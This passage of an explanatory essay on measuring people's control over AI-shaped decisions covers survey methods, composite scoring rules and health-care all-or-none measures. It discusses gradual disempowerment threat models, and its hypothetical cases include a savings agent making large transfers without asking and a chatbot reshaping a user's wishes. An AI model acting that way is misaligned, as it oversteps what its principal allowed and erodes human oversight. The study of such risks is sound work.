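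The estimated effect of the software is the difference between the two changes:

(55 − 60) − (58 − 60) = −5 − (−2) = −3 percentage points.

Anyone who looked only at the exposed applicants would have attributed all five points to the software. Difference-in-differences, which also uses data on unexposed applicants, gives the right answer only under certain assumptions.

- **The two groups would have changed equally without the software.** This fails if employers adopted it because applications were flooding in, since overworked recruiters would have paid less attention to each applicant anyway. Earlier surveys can show whether the two groups used to move together, though they can't prove that this would have continued.
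- **The software had no effect on the comparison group.** If it indirectly caused one of that group's two lost points, the true effect on exposed applicants is −4.
- **Nobody reacted early.** An employer that dismissed its recruiters before the first survey, in preparation for the software, would already have a low starting figure.
- **The groups contain similar people each time.** If applicants who insist on dealing with a person start avoiding employers that use the software, the surveys will be comparing different people.
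- **The answers keep the same meaning.** A new disclosure law could change what exposed applicants report without changing their control.

The three-point fall is also subject to chance. If each survey included 1,000 new people from each group, the 95% margin of error would be about six points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a nine-point fall to a three-point rise. Reducing the margin to about two points would take roughly 10,000 people per group in each survey. Interviewing the same people twice would usually require fewer.

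The average can also hide changes in both directions. A net fall of three points could mean that 3 in 100 applicants lost control, or that 10 lost it and 7 gained it. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by surveying the same people over time.

### When individuals keep control and society loses it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society as a whole without any AI system deceiving or disobeying them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, sets out the argument. Economies and governments mostly serve people's interests, in part because they depend on people as workers, consumers and voters. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. AI systems may also outcompete people because they pursue their instructions more ruthlessly. The problem can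 spread because companies that no longer depend on workers can still influence governments. People might eventually lose their influence permanently.

Each person could pass a test of individual control and still be unable to change the outcome. Suppose ten million savers have AI agents that vote their shares in company elections. Every saver can see her agent's votes and change them within a minute, and each agent does what its owner asked, which is to earn a good return. Together, the agents elect directors who replace most of the companies' employees with AI. A saver who objects can change her own vote, but it makes no difference unless millions of others change theirs. Measuring what AI changed also requires a baseline, because many savers had no more say when human fund managers voted for them.

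Surveys of individuals might even show improvement. According to 80,000 Hours, the first companies and politicians to adopt AI experience success rather than disempowerment, which encourages their competitors to adopt it too.

A before-and-after comparison wouldn't detect the loss either. If AI weakens everyone's influence over the government, it affects exposed and unexposed applicants alike, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect. AI could have caused some or all of the two-point fall in the comparison group. Researchers would have to compare whole countries that adopt AI at different speeds, or follow collective measures such as who belongs to decisive coalitions, to detect this effect.

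*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilization is heading and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. People could meet both conditions and still hold formal authority. By this definition, delegation isn't disempowerment as long as people can still change the goals and the rules. The paper scores human influence from 0 to 1 but notes that the score doesn't show how that influence is distributed. A score of 0.6 might describe a society in which everyone has a moderate say or one in which a few executives have nearly all the influence.

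*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) responds to the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate. It finds that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. There is good reason to question that assumption, because a gradual loss gives people time to react, and workers who lose their jobs can still vote to tax or restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the early benefits will weaken the urge to react until it is too late. Which side is right depends on whether people notice the loss while they can still reverse it, and nobody has the measurements to tell.

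80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are. It lists further reasons for doubt: advanced AI might help people solve the problem, systems that aren't scheming might never cause a catastrophe, and a future in which people have handed over control might turn out to be good. Better measurement can't settle the last of these, because it is a dispute about how much control matters.

### Power over AI itself

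*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes to measure how much power technology companies, governments, researchers and other groups have to shape AI. The index would combine several dimensions of that power, including its bases, means, scope and degree. For a large AI developer, these might be, respectively, its computing capacity, its ability to set terms for its customers, the range of industries that rely on it, and how far those industries have to adapt to its decisions.

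The index doesn't exist yet. Kim and colleagues recommend using the Delphi method to choose its contents. In this method, experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They hope the index will influence policy as the Human Development Index did, by drawing attention to something that economic figures leave out. They also note common mistakes in measuring power, such as reducing it to a single number or to resources like money. A composite index risks the first mistake unless its designers also publish a score for each dimension.

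Kim and colleagues focus on power that one group exercises over another. They quote the political scientist Robert Dahl's classic definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Later theorists added the power to keep options off the agenda and the power to shape what people want. The shortlist in the insurer's panel keeps options off the agenda, and a chatbot that talks Ana out of caring about hiking shapes what she wants.

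A group's power over AI and a person's control over her own decisions can change independently. If two AI developers merged, the disparity in power between companies and the public would probably grow immediately, while Ana's savings agent would keep following her instructions as before. She would, however, have fewer companies to switch to if the merged company later changed its terms. Conversely, a law that gave every rejected applicant a prompt human review could increase Ana's control over her job search without reducing any developer's power to decide how its models work.

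## Combining domains, with all-or-nothing scoring and its alternatives

Suppose a new law gives Ana a prompt human review of her job rejection, and the same month her savings agent stops following her instructions. She has gained control in one domain and lost it in another. Whether her overall control has risen or fallen depends on the rule that combines the domains. Economists who measure poverty and officials who measure the quality of health care have argued over such rules for about twenty years. Their arithmetic applies directly to control, but some of their reasons for preferring one rule to another don't.

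### Five rules for a single score

Suppose researchers score people from 0 to 1 in health, finance and work, and a person passes a domain at 0.6. Grace scores 0.9 in health, 0.9 in finance and 0.3 in work. Hugo scores 0.7 in all three.

| Rule | How it works | Grace | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Add the scores and divide by three | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the cube root | 0.62 | 0.70 |
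| Lowest domain score | Keep only the worst score | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Pass count | Count the domains at or above the cutoff | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All-or-nothing | Pass only if every domain passes | Fail | Pass |

With the average, a high score in one domain can fully make up for a low score in another. Grace's control over her health and money offsets her weak position at work, so she ties with Hugo. The geometric mean allows less of this compensation and falls below the average whenever the scores are unequal. Taking the lowest score or using all-or-nothing scoring allows none.

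The rules also differ in how much an improvement raises the combined score. If Grace's score in any one domain rises by 0.1, her average rises by 0.03. Her geometric mean rises by 0.06 if the improvement is at work but only 0.02 if it is in health. Her all-or-nothing score doesn't change in either case, because 0.4 at work is still a fail.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. Someone with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 0 overall. If her lowest score rises to 0.01, a change too small for any survey to detect, her overall score rises to 0.20. Researchers who use this rule need to be sure that a zero means no control at all.

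Often researchers will only know whether a person passes each domain. Write 1 for control and 0 for its absence, in the order health, finance, work, and take five people who score 111, 110, 101, 011 and 000. The average is

(3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 15 = 60%.

Only one of the five people passes all three domains, so the all-or-nothing share is 20%. Four pass at least two, so a two-of-three rule gives 80%. A government could truthfully report either figure for the same five people. When each domain is scored one or zero, the geometric mean and the lowest score give the same result as all-or-nothing scoring, because a single zero makes both zero.

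Suppose a second group scores 111, 111, 111, 000 and 000. In both groups, 60% of people have control in each domain and the average is 60%. But the all-or-nothing share in the second group is 60%, three times as high, because the same two people lack control in every domain. As with the UN's indicator 5.6.1, researchers can detect this difference only if they ask the same people about every domain.

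### The Alkire-Foster method

Alkire and Foster's method, which the agriculture index also uses, tracks how losses overlap. In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2009) thought existing rules for deciding who is poor were reasonable for two dimensions of poverty but less so for more. They also wanted a measure that works with ordinal data, meaning answers that have an order but no fixed distance between them. Many answers about control are ordinal. For example, "usually" is more than "sometimes", but we can't say by how much.

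The method uses a cutoff within each domain to determine whether a person is deprived there, which here means that she lacks control. It then uses a second cutoff, across domains, to determine whether she is deprived overall. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, sets out the steps, which for control are as follows.

1. Give person i a mark g for each domain j: gᵢⱼ = 1 if her score is below that domain's cutoff, and 0 otherwise.
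2. Choose a weight w for each domain, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Add up her weighted marks to get her deprivation score: cᵢ = Σ wⱼgᵢⱼ.
4. Count her as deprived overall if cᵢ ≥ k, where k is the second cutoff.
5. Divide the number of deprived people, q, by the whole population, n, to get the headcount ratio: H = q ÷ n.
6. Average the deprivation scores of the deprived people to get the intensity, A.
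7. Multiply the two to get the adjusted headcount ratio: M₀ = H × A.

The earlier rules counted the domains where a person has control, but this method counts the domains where she has lost it. Requiring control in every domain therefore means counting her as deprived if she has lost it in any domain, which economists call the union approach. The intersection approach counts her as deprived only if she has lost control in every domain.

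With equal weights, each domain counts for 1/3, and the five people have deprivation scores of 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1.

| | Deprived in at least one domain | Deprived in at least two domains |
|---|---|---|
| Second cutoff, k | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| People who count as deprived | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Headcount ratio, H | 80% | 20% |
| Intensity, A | (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 50% | 100% |
| Adjusted headcount ratio, M₀ | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

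At the lower cutoff, H is 80%, which is 100% minus the all-or-nothing score of 20%. M₀ is 40%, which is 100% minus the average of 60%. At the higher cutoff, the three people who lack control in only one domain no longer count as deprived, and the method replaces their deprivation scores with zeros, a step Alkire and Foster call censoring. Censoring directs attention to the people with the most losses, but it leaves three real losses of control out of the total.

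M₀ reflects some changes that the headcount misses. If the person with 110 also loses control of her finances, her pattern becomes 100. At the lower cutoff, H stays at 80% because she already counted as deprived, while M₀ rises from 0.40 to 0.47. Alkire and colleagues consider the headcount inadequate on its own for this reason, and the all-or-nothing share has the same defect.

The weights can also make one domain essential without making all of them essential. If health has a weight of 1/2, the other two domains have 1/4 each, and k is 1/2, a person counts as deprived if she lacks control over her health, or over both her money and her work. Of the five people, 011 and 000 count as deprived, so 60% count as in control. This rule may be closer to what many people think than either a two-of-three rule or a requirement to pass every domain.

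Alkire and Foster suggest that M₀ can serve as a measure of "unfreedom", which makes it attractive for a study of control. They rely on a theory that ranks people's freedom by the number of options they have, so counting deprivations is like counting missing options. This comparison holds only if the domains are about equally valuable. It also has the same weakness as counting options, which ignores how similar the options are.

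### The case for requiring every domain

The argument for all-or-nothing scoring runs as follows:

1. Control over health, money and work is each essential.
2. Control in one domain can't repair a loss in another.
3. Averages hide such losses.
4. So a person should count as in control only if she passes every domain.

Control in each domain is, by definition, essential to having control over all three, which is what the all-or-nothing share measures. It is much harder to defend the claim that a person who lacks control in one domain has no real control over her life. Someone with $200 in savings, for example, may not care how an agent invests it. Alkire and Foster accept that the union approach would suit a case in which sufficiency in every dimension were truly essential for avoiding poverty, but they add that a shortfall in a single dimension may reflect something other than poverty. Similarly,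 a low score for control over money may only mean that the researchers mistook willing delegation for a loss of control.

The claim about repair holds even though money can restore control in other domains. The patient whose insurer would pay for only one treatment could have chosen freely if she had been rich, and a worker with savings can afford to turn down a bad job. But when money gives the patient access to other treatments, her health score should rise too, so letting a high finance score offset a low health score would count the same benefit twice. The claim still doesn't justify all-or-nothing scoring, which treats Ana, who can't use her savings agent to reverse a job rejection, the same as someone who has lost her say over her savings and her surgery too, even though Ana has more control.

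Averages do hide losses. The 60% average doesn't match any of the five people's results, and it doesn't show that one of them has no control in any domain. The all-or-nothing share of 20% doesn't show this either, since the other four could each lack control in one domain or in all three. Publishing the separate results reveals both kinds of loss, so the premise that averages hide losses is a reason to publish more figures, whichever one goes in the headline.

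The argument for all-or-nothing scoring is stronger for criteria within a domain than for whole domains. *Component Measures*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, recommends this scoring especially where completing only part of a set of tasks brings no benefit. Some criteria for control fit that description. Human review, for example, does nothing for Ana unless the recruiter both reads her file and can change the result. Domains are different, because control over an operation is worth having even without control at work.

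### The dispute in health care

The best-developed debate about all-or-nothing scoring is about patient care. Nolan and Berwick (2006) proposed judging care by the share of patients who receive every treatment step they need, instead of the average share of steps that patients receive. They wrote that health care "should not be satisfied with partial credit or incomplete execution" (quoted in Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen, 2015, *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance*). A patient who needs six steps and receives five may still come to harm, even though a score of 83% looks like good care.

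The measure soon drew critics. Van Matre described three diabetes patients: A receives all five recommended elements of care, B almost all of them, and C none. The all-or-none measure doesn't distinguish B from C. In their reply, *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality*, Nolan and Berwick agreed that their own example was no use for comparing those two patients. They wrote that it was meant to show the difference between A and B, and that any such measure suits some purposes and not others. Chelmowski objected that a patient whose yearly foot examination was a week late counts the same as one who hasn't had one for years. Nolan and Berwick answered that this comes from turning a continuous quantity into a yes or no, which other measures do too, and that all-or-none scoring works best for steps that are naturally yes or no, such as prescribing a drug.

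By that standard, all-or-nothing scoring suits only some criteria for control. An applicant either has a right to human review or doesn't, but her understanding of how the software evaluated her application is a matter of degree.

Nolan and Berwick also wanted to expose flaws in how hospitals and clinics organize care, and to place responsibility on the organizations that could fix them. A hospital with a low score can find the step its staff keep missing. This aim doesn't carry over to a score for several domains. If Ana fails because of her employer, another person because of his bank and a third because of her insurer, no single organization is responsible for the low share, and none has much reason to act on it.

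Evidence on whether all-or-none measures identify better care is mixed. In a study of infections after surgery cited by CMS, patients were less likely to get an infection at hospitals that did better on an all-or-none score for prevention, but no individual step was significantly associated with infection. That could mean that the steps work only in combination, or that hospitals that complete every step are better run in other ways.

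The less encouraging example is SEP-1, a set of steps for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which CMS introduced in 2015. A hospital gets credit only if it carries out every step, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*, which also notes concern that the measure leads doctors to overuse broad-spectrum antibiotics. *Driving blind* (Wang, Strich and colleagues, 2020) reports that systematic reviews had found only low-quality evidence for most of the steps, and that CMS had removed only some of the unproven ones. In 2023 CMS announced that it would tie hospitals' pay to the measure. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford et al., 2025) reviewed 17 observational studies and found no moderate- or high-level evidence linking the measure to fewer deaths. All 17 studies had weaknesses that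 could bias their results, so a benefit remains possible.

This is mainly a criticism of the steps CMS chose, and averaging them would have kept the weak ones. But all-or-none scoring makes a badly chosen step more harmful, because a hospital that omits it for a good reason loses all credit. REBEL EM's *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality* quotes Ford et al.'s warning that an all-or-nothing mandate "may disempower clinicians from providing personalized care". Similarly, if a measure of control required people to approve every transaction, companies that wanted a good score would interrupt customers who had chosen full delegation.

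The choice of scoring rule affects rankings more in some cases than in others. Shwartz and colleagues describe how Reeves and colleagues compared five ways to score British family practices. In an analysis of 16 practices and 200 measures, 56% of the practices moved by more than a quarter of the ranking when the researchers averaged by patient instead of by measure. In another analysis, with 60 practices and three conditions, most methods agreed closely, but the all-or-none rankings differed more from the rest.

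Eapen and colleagues, in *Comparison of composite measure methodologies* (2011), found much closer agreement. They scored 334 hospitals on heart attack treatment, first by an all-or-none rule and then by the share of all needed steps that staff carried out. The two rankings correlated at 0.93, and both scores were only modestly related to deaths within 30 days. The choice of scoring rule may therefore matter little to someone who only wants to identify the best hospitals. For control over decisions, the level of the score matters as well as the ranking, because 20% and 60% would lead to very different headlines even if every country kept the same rank.

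One method that Reeves and colleagues tested counts a patient as a success if she receives at least 70% of the steps. This is a sensible compromise for a long list, but with only three domains it would be the same as all-or-nothing scoring, because two out of three is 67%.

### Small errors and large falls

All-or-nothing shares are low partly for arithmetical reasons. Suppose 80% of people have control in each of three domains, and that having it in one domain makes a person neither more nor less likely to have it in another. The share with control in all three is

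0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%.

As with indicator 5.6.1, the share depends on how control in different domains is correlated. It would be 80% if the same people lacked control in every domain, and 40% if nobody lacked it in more than one. Autonomy in different domains was moderately related in Chad, so a real result would probably fall between 51% and 80%. Each of these figures would accurately describe how people's control overlaps.

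Errors in measurement cause a different problem. Suppose each domain's test recognizes real control 90% of the time, with independent errors. A person who has control everywhere passes all three tests only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

of the time. If researchers test her again a year later, she has a 27% chance of failing even if she passed the first time and nothing in her life has changed. A longer list of criteria makes this worse. With twelve criteria, four for each domain, and tests that are each right 95% of the time about someone who meets them all, she passes

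0.95¹² = 54%

of the time. CMS warns that one unreliable component contaminates an entire all-or-none score.

Some errors go the other way. Say the tests also wrongly pass 10% of the people who lack control in a domain. If 80% truly have it, the share who pass that domain's test is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

If the domains are independent, the measured all-or-nothing share is 0.74³, or 41%, when the true figure is 0.80³, or 51%. Errors that lower each domain's result by six points therefore lower the combined result by ten. If a country improved its questionnaire, millions more people could appear to have gained control over their lives even if their actual control hadn't changed.

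Errors can also be correlated. A respondent who thinks "AI" means only robots may give wrong answers about all three domains. If errors were perfectly shared, so that a person's tests were either all right or all wrong, someone with control in every domain would pass all three tests 90% of the time, compared with 73% if the errors were independent, and someone with no control in any domain would pass all three 10% of the time, compared with 0.1%. More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, so researchers need a different source, such as the employer's records or a test with planted errors.

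A two-of-three rule tolerates errors better. Under the original assumptions, someone with control everywhere passes it 97% of the time. But it also passes more people who shouldn't pass. Someone with control in only one domain has a 17% chance of wrongly passing, compared with less than 1% under all-or-nothing scoring. Researchers who mainly want to avoid declaring people in control when they aren't therefore have good reason to use the stricter rule, even though it fails many people who have control everywhere.

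### Weights, and adding a domain

All-or-nothing scoring has the advantage that nobody has to choose weights. Alkire and colleagues point out that changing the weights doesn't change who is identified under either the union or the intersection approach. But they add that the result becomes extremely sensitive to the choice of dimensions. Adding a single domain to the list can be enough to make a person fail.

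Suppose researchers add housing, because landlords have started using software to screen tenants, and 80% of people have control there too. If control over housing decisions is independent of control in the other domains, the all-or-nothing share falls from 51% to 41%, although nobody has lost control of anything. The average stays at 80%. Alkire and Foster warned of this problem with the union approach, which labels most of the population as poor once there are many dimensions. Researchers who add a domain should publish the old series alongside the new one for several years.

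Averaging requires a choice of weights, and equal weights are one such choice. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018) make this point about England's patient experience scores in *The problem with composite indicators*. The scores' designers weighted every question equally because they had no robust evidence for doing otherwise, but the same lack of evidence counts against equal weights. Barclay and colleagues also note that a hospital could reach almost any rank if the weights could be chosen freely enough.

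Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. In one American ranking of hospitals, reputation, death rates and structure each counted for a third, but reputation had the strongest correlation with the final score, according to CMS. Components with widely varying scores dominate those where everybody scores about the same. If most people scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on health but anywhere from 0 to 1 on work, an index with equal weights would mostly rank people by their control at work.

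A common remedy is to convert each result to a z-score:

z = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation.

Converting components to z-scores gives them a similar spread, but it is a poor choice for measuring control because it only compares people with each other. If everyone lost the same amount of control over work, the z-scores would not change. Measuring each person against a fixed cutoff avoids this problem.

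Counting decisions instead of domains produces another kind of weighting, which health researchers call opportunity scoring. They divide the number of times staff gave the right care by the number of chances they had to give it. Suppose Ana's agent made 300 transactions in a year, all of them as she had instructed except the three large transfers it made without asking. She also made one decision about her knee and received one job rejection that she couldn't contest. Opportunity scoring gives her

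(1 + 297 + 0) ÷ (1 + 300 + 1) = 99%.

The rejection barely affects her overall percentage, because the agent's transactions outnumber all the other decisions in her life. If researchers instead calculate a percentage for each domain and then average the three, she gets 66%.

People could also choose their own weights. Shwartz and colleagues mention software that lets users change the weights in a ranking and see the effect. This suits a measure of control because people differ in what they most want to control. But preferences can adapt to a loss of control, so researchers should collect the weights before a system is introduced and keep them fixed.

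### Partial gains

Two programmes could help the original five people. One gives the person with no control a say over his health and money, which moves him from 000 to 110. The other gives the person with 110 a way to contest decisions at work, which moves her to 111.

| | Before | Helping the person with 000 | Helping the person with 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing share | 20% | 20% | 40% |
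| Average | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| M₀, deprived in at least one domain | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The all-or-nothing share gives no credit for the programme that restores more control to the person who had least. An agency with a target based on that share would do best by helping only people who are one domain short. This would be defensible if having control in every domain had some special value, but the case for requiring every domain doesn't establish that it does.

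Cutoffs within a domain create a similar incentive. Barclay and colleagues describe a British rating for stroke care in which a hospital earns 100 points if its median delay before a clot-dissolving treatment is below 30 minutes, and 90 if it is between 30 and 40. A few seconds can cost it ten points. They recommend sliding between the two scores, so that a delay of 37 minutes earns

100 − 10 × (37 − 30) ÷ (40 − 30) = 93.

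Researchers could do the same for the time an employer takes to review a rejection. A review that arrives one day after a five-day limit is nearly as useful as one that meets it, unless the employer fills the job on the sixth day. In that case, the sharp cutoff is right because Ana can no longer get the job after the fifth day.

### Missing answers and domains that don't apply

Missing answers affect all-or-nothing scoring unevenly. If a person fails one domain, she fails overall, even if she skipped the questions about the others. If she passes two domains and skips the third, her overall result is unknown.

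Say researchers survey 1,100 people. Of these, 1,000 answer everything and 420 of them pass all three domains. The other 100 skip at least one domain. Among them, 40 have already failed a domain that they did answer, and 60 have passed everything they answered. Leaving out all 100 gives an all-or-nothing share of 42%. Depending on how the 60 would have answered, the true share among the people surveyed could be anywhere from

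420 ÷ 1,100 = 38% to (420 + 60) ÷ 1,100 = 44%.

Publishing that range is more honest than assuming that people who skipped questions are like those who answered. Statisticians can narrow it by estimating the missing results from the available ones. Teixeira-Pinto and Normand (2008) built a statistical model for hospital scores because raw averages ignore missing data and the correlation between results for the same patient. Such a model still needs an assumption about why the answers are missing. In studies of AI-shaped decisions, the reason is often the thing researchers want to measure, since a person who never learned that software judged her can't say whether she could contest its output. If she answers "don't know" when asked whether software was used, researchers should record that as a failure of notice.

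Institutions can also benefit from missing data. Barclay and colleagues found that several hospital ratings average whatever measures are available, and that in the American star ratings, hospitals that reported on more areas did systematically worse. An employer that kept no records of its reviews would benefit if its score were averaged the same way.

A domain that doesn't apply should be treated differently from a missing answer. A retired man who faces no decisions about work, for example, shouldn't fail the work domain. *Development and Psychometric Validation of a Multidimensional Clinical Coding Quality Assessment Instrument*, which presents a checklist for hospital records, leaves items that don't apply out of the total. If eight of its eleven items apply and seven of those are satisfactory, the score is 7 ÷ 8, or 87.5%.

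Scoring people only on the domains that apply to them works well for averages, but under all-or-nothing scoring it favours people with fewer domains, who have fewer chances to fail. If people had an independent 80% chance of passing each domain, 64% of retired people would pass both of theirs, but only 51% of workers would pass all three. Hospital ratings show how large the effect can be. Specialty hospitals report fewer measures than general ones, and in 2015, according to Barclay and colleagues, 87% of them received four or five stars, compared with 28% of all hospitals. Some of them may be better, but nobody can tell from the star ratings. A survey of control should publish separate results for people with two and three domains.

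It also needs a strict test of when a domain applies. Someone who stopped looking for work after software rejected her forty times has no current applications, but dropping the work domain for that reason would wrongly raise her score. The domain would still count if the test asked whether she had faced a consequential decision about work in the past year, or had wanted to and given up.

### Ana's scores under two theories of delegation

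Ana's own result depends on the theory of delegation. One theory counts only the choices she makes herself, and the other also counts Sen's indirect control.

In this example, she took the chatbot's answer to her doctor, asked about the risks and then decided for herself whether to have the operation, so she passes the health domain under both theories. The employer never told her about the software and offers no review, so she fails the work domain under both.

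Only finance is in dispute. If she has to make each choice herself, her score is the share of transactions that she approved in advance:

9 ÷ 300 = 3%.

If her instructions are enough, the best score to use is the 75% (9 of 12) for the large transfers she had reserved for her own approval, because that is where she told the agent what mattered to her. With a cutoff of 70%, she passes under this second theory but fails under the first.

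| | Only her own choices count | Choices that follow her wishes count too |
|---|---|---|
| Health, finance, work | 100 | 110 |
| Average | 33% | 67% |
| Two-of-three | Fail | Pass |
| All-or-nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Deprivation score, cᵢ | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The choice of delegation theory doubles her average and reverses her result under the two-of-three rule. It doesn't change her all-or-nothing result, because she fails on the job rejection under either theory. All-or-nothing scoring avoids this philosophical dispute only because of the facts of her case. If the employer gave her a real chance to have the rejection overturned, she would score 101 under one theory and 111 under the other, and the choice of theory would determine whether she counts as in control of her life.

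The second theory suits her savings better, because she hired the agent to avoid making 300 choices. But 75% would be too generous if she had ignored a fictitious transfer in a reliance drill. She would also fail under both theories if the cutoff were 80%.

### A report that shows both

*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a "Human Impact Scorecard" that lists several effects of an AI system on people's lives, some in numbers and some in words, so that buyers can compare products. A similar layout would suit a survey of control. The table gives invented results for the 1,000 people above who answered everything, all of whom faced decisions involving AI in all three domains.

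| Result | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Control over health decisions | 76% |
| Control over financial decisions | 73% |
| Control over work decisions | 57% |
| Control in all three domains | 42% |
| Control in exactly two | 32% |
| Control in exactly one | 16% |
| Control in none | 10% |

A reader can see at once that work is the weakest domain and that one person in ten has no control anywhere. If the domains were independent, the share with control in all three would be

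0.76 × 0.73 × 0.57 = 32%.

The actual share of people who keep control in all three domains, 42%, is higher than it would be if losses in each domain were independent. Losses therefore tend to fall on the same people, and a follow-up study should find out who they are. The average of the three domains is 69%, and M₀, counting people who lack control in at least one domain, is 0.31. M₀ is worth adding because it can be broken down by group. The figure for the whole population is the average of the figures for its groups, weighted by their size, so researchers could work out how much of the total comes from older people or from those without a degree.

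The report should give the uncertainty next to each figure. For a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about three percentage points for the larger shares and two for the smaller ones. The all-or-nothing share should also appear with its range for missing answers, 38% to 44%, and an estimate of how often the tests are wrong. Researchers could get that estimate by interviewing a few hundred of the same people again two weeks later. If many of them changed from pass to fail in that time, the 42% is probably too low.

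Before collecting data, researchers should publish the domains, the cutoffs, the theory of delegation and the rule for domains that don't apply. Afterwards they should recalculate the results using reasonable alternatives to these choices. If requiring people to make each financial choice themselves cut the finance result from 73% to 40%, readers would need to know that before comparing the result with last year's or another country's.
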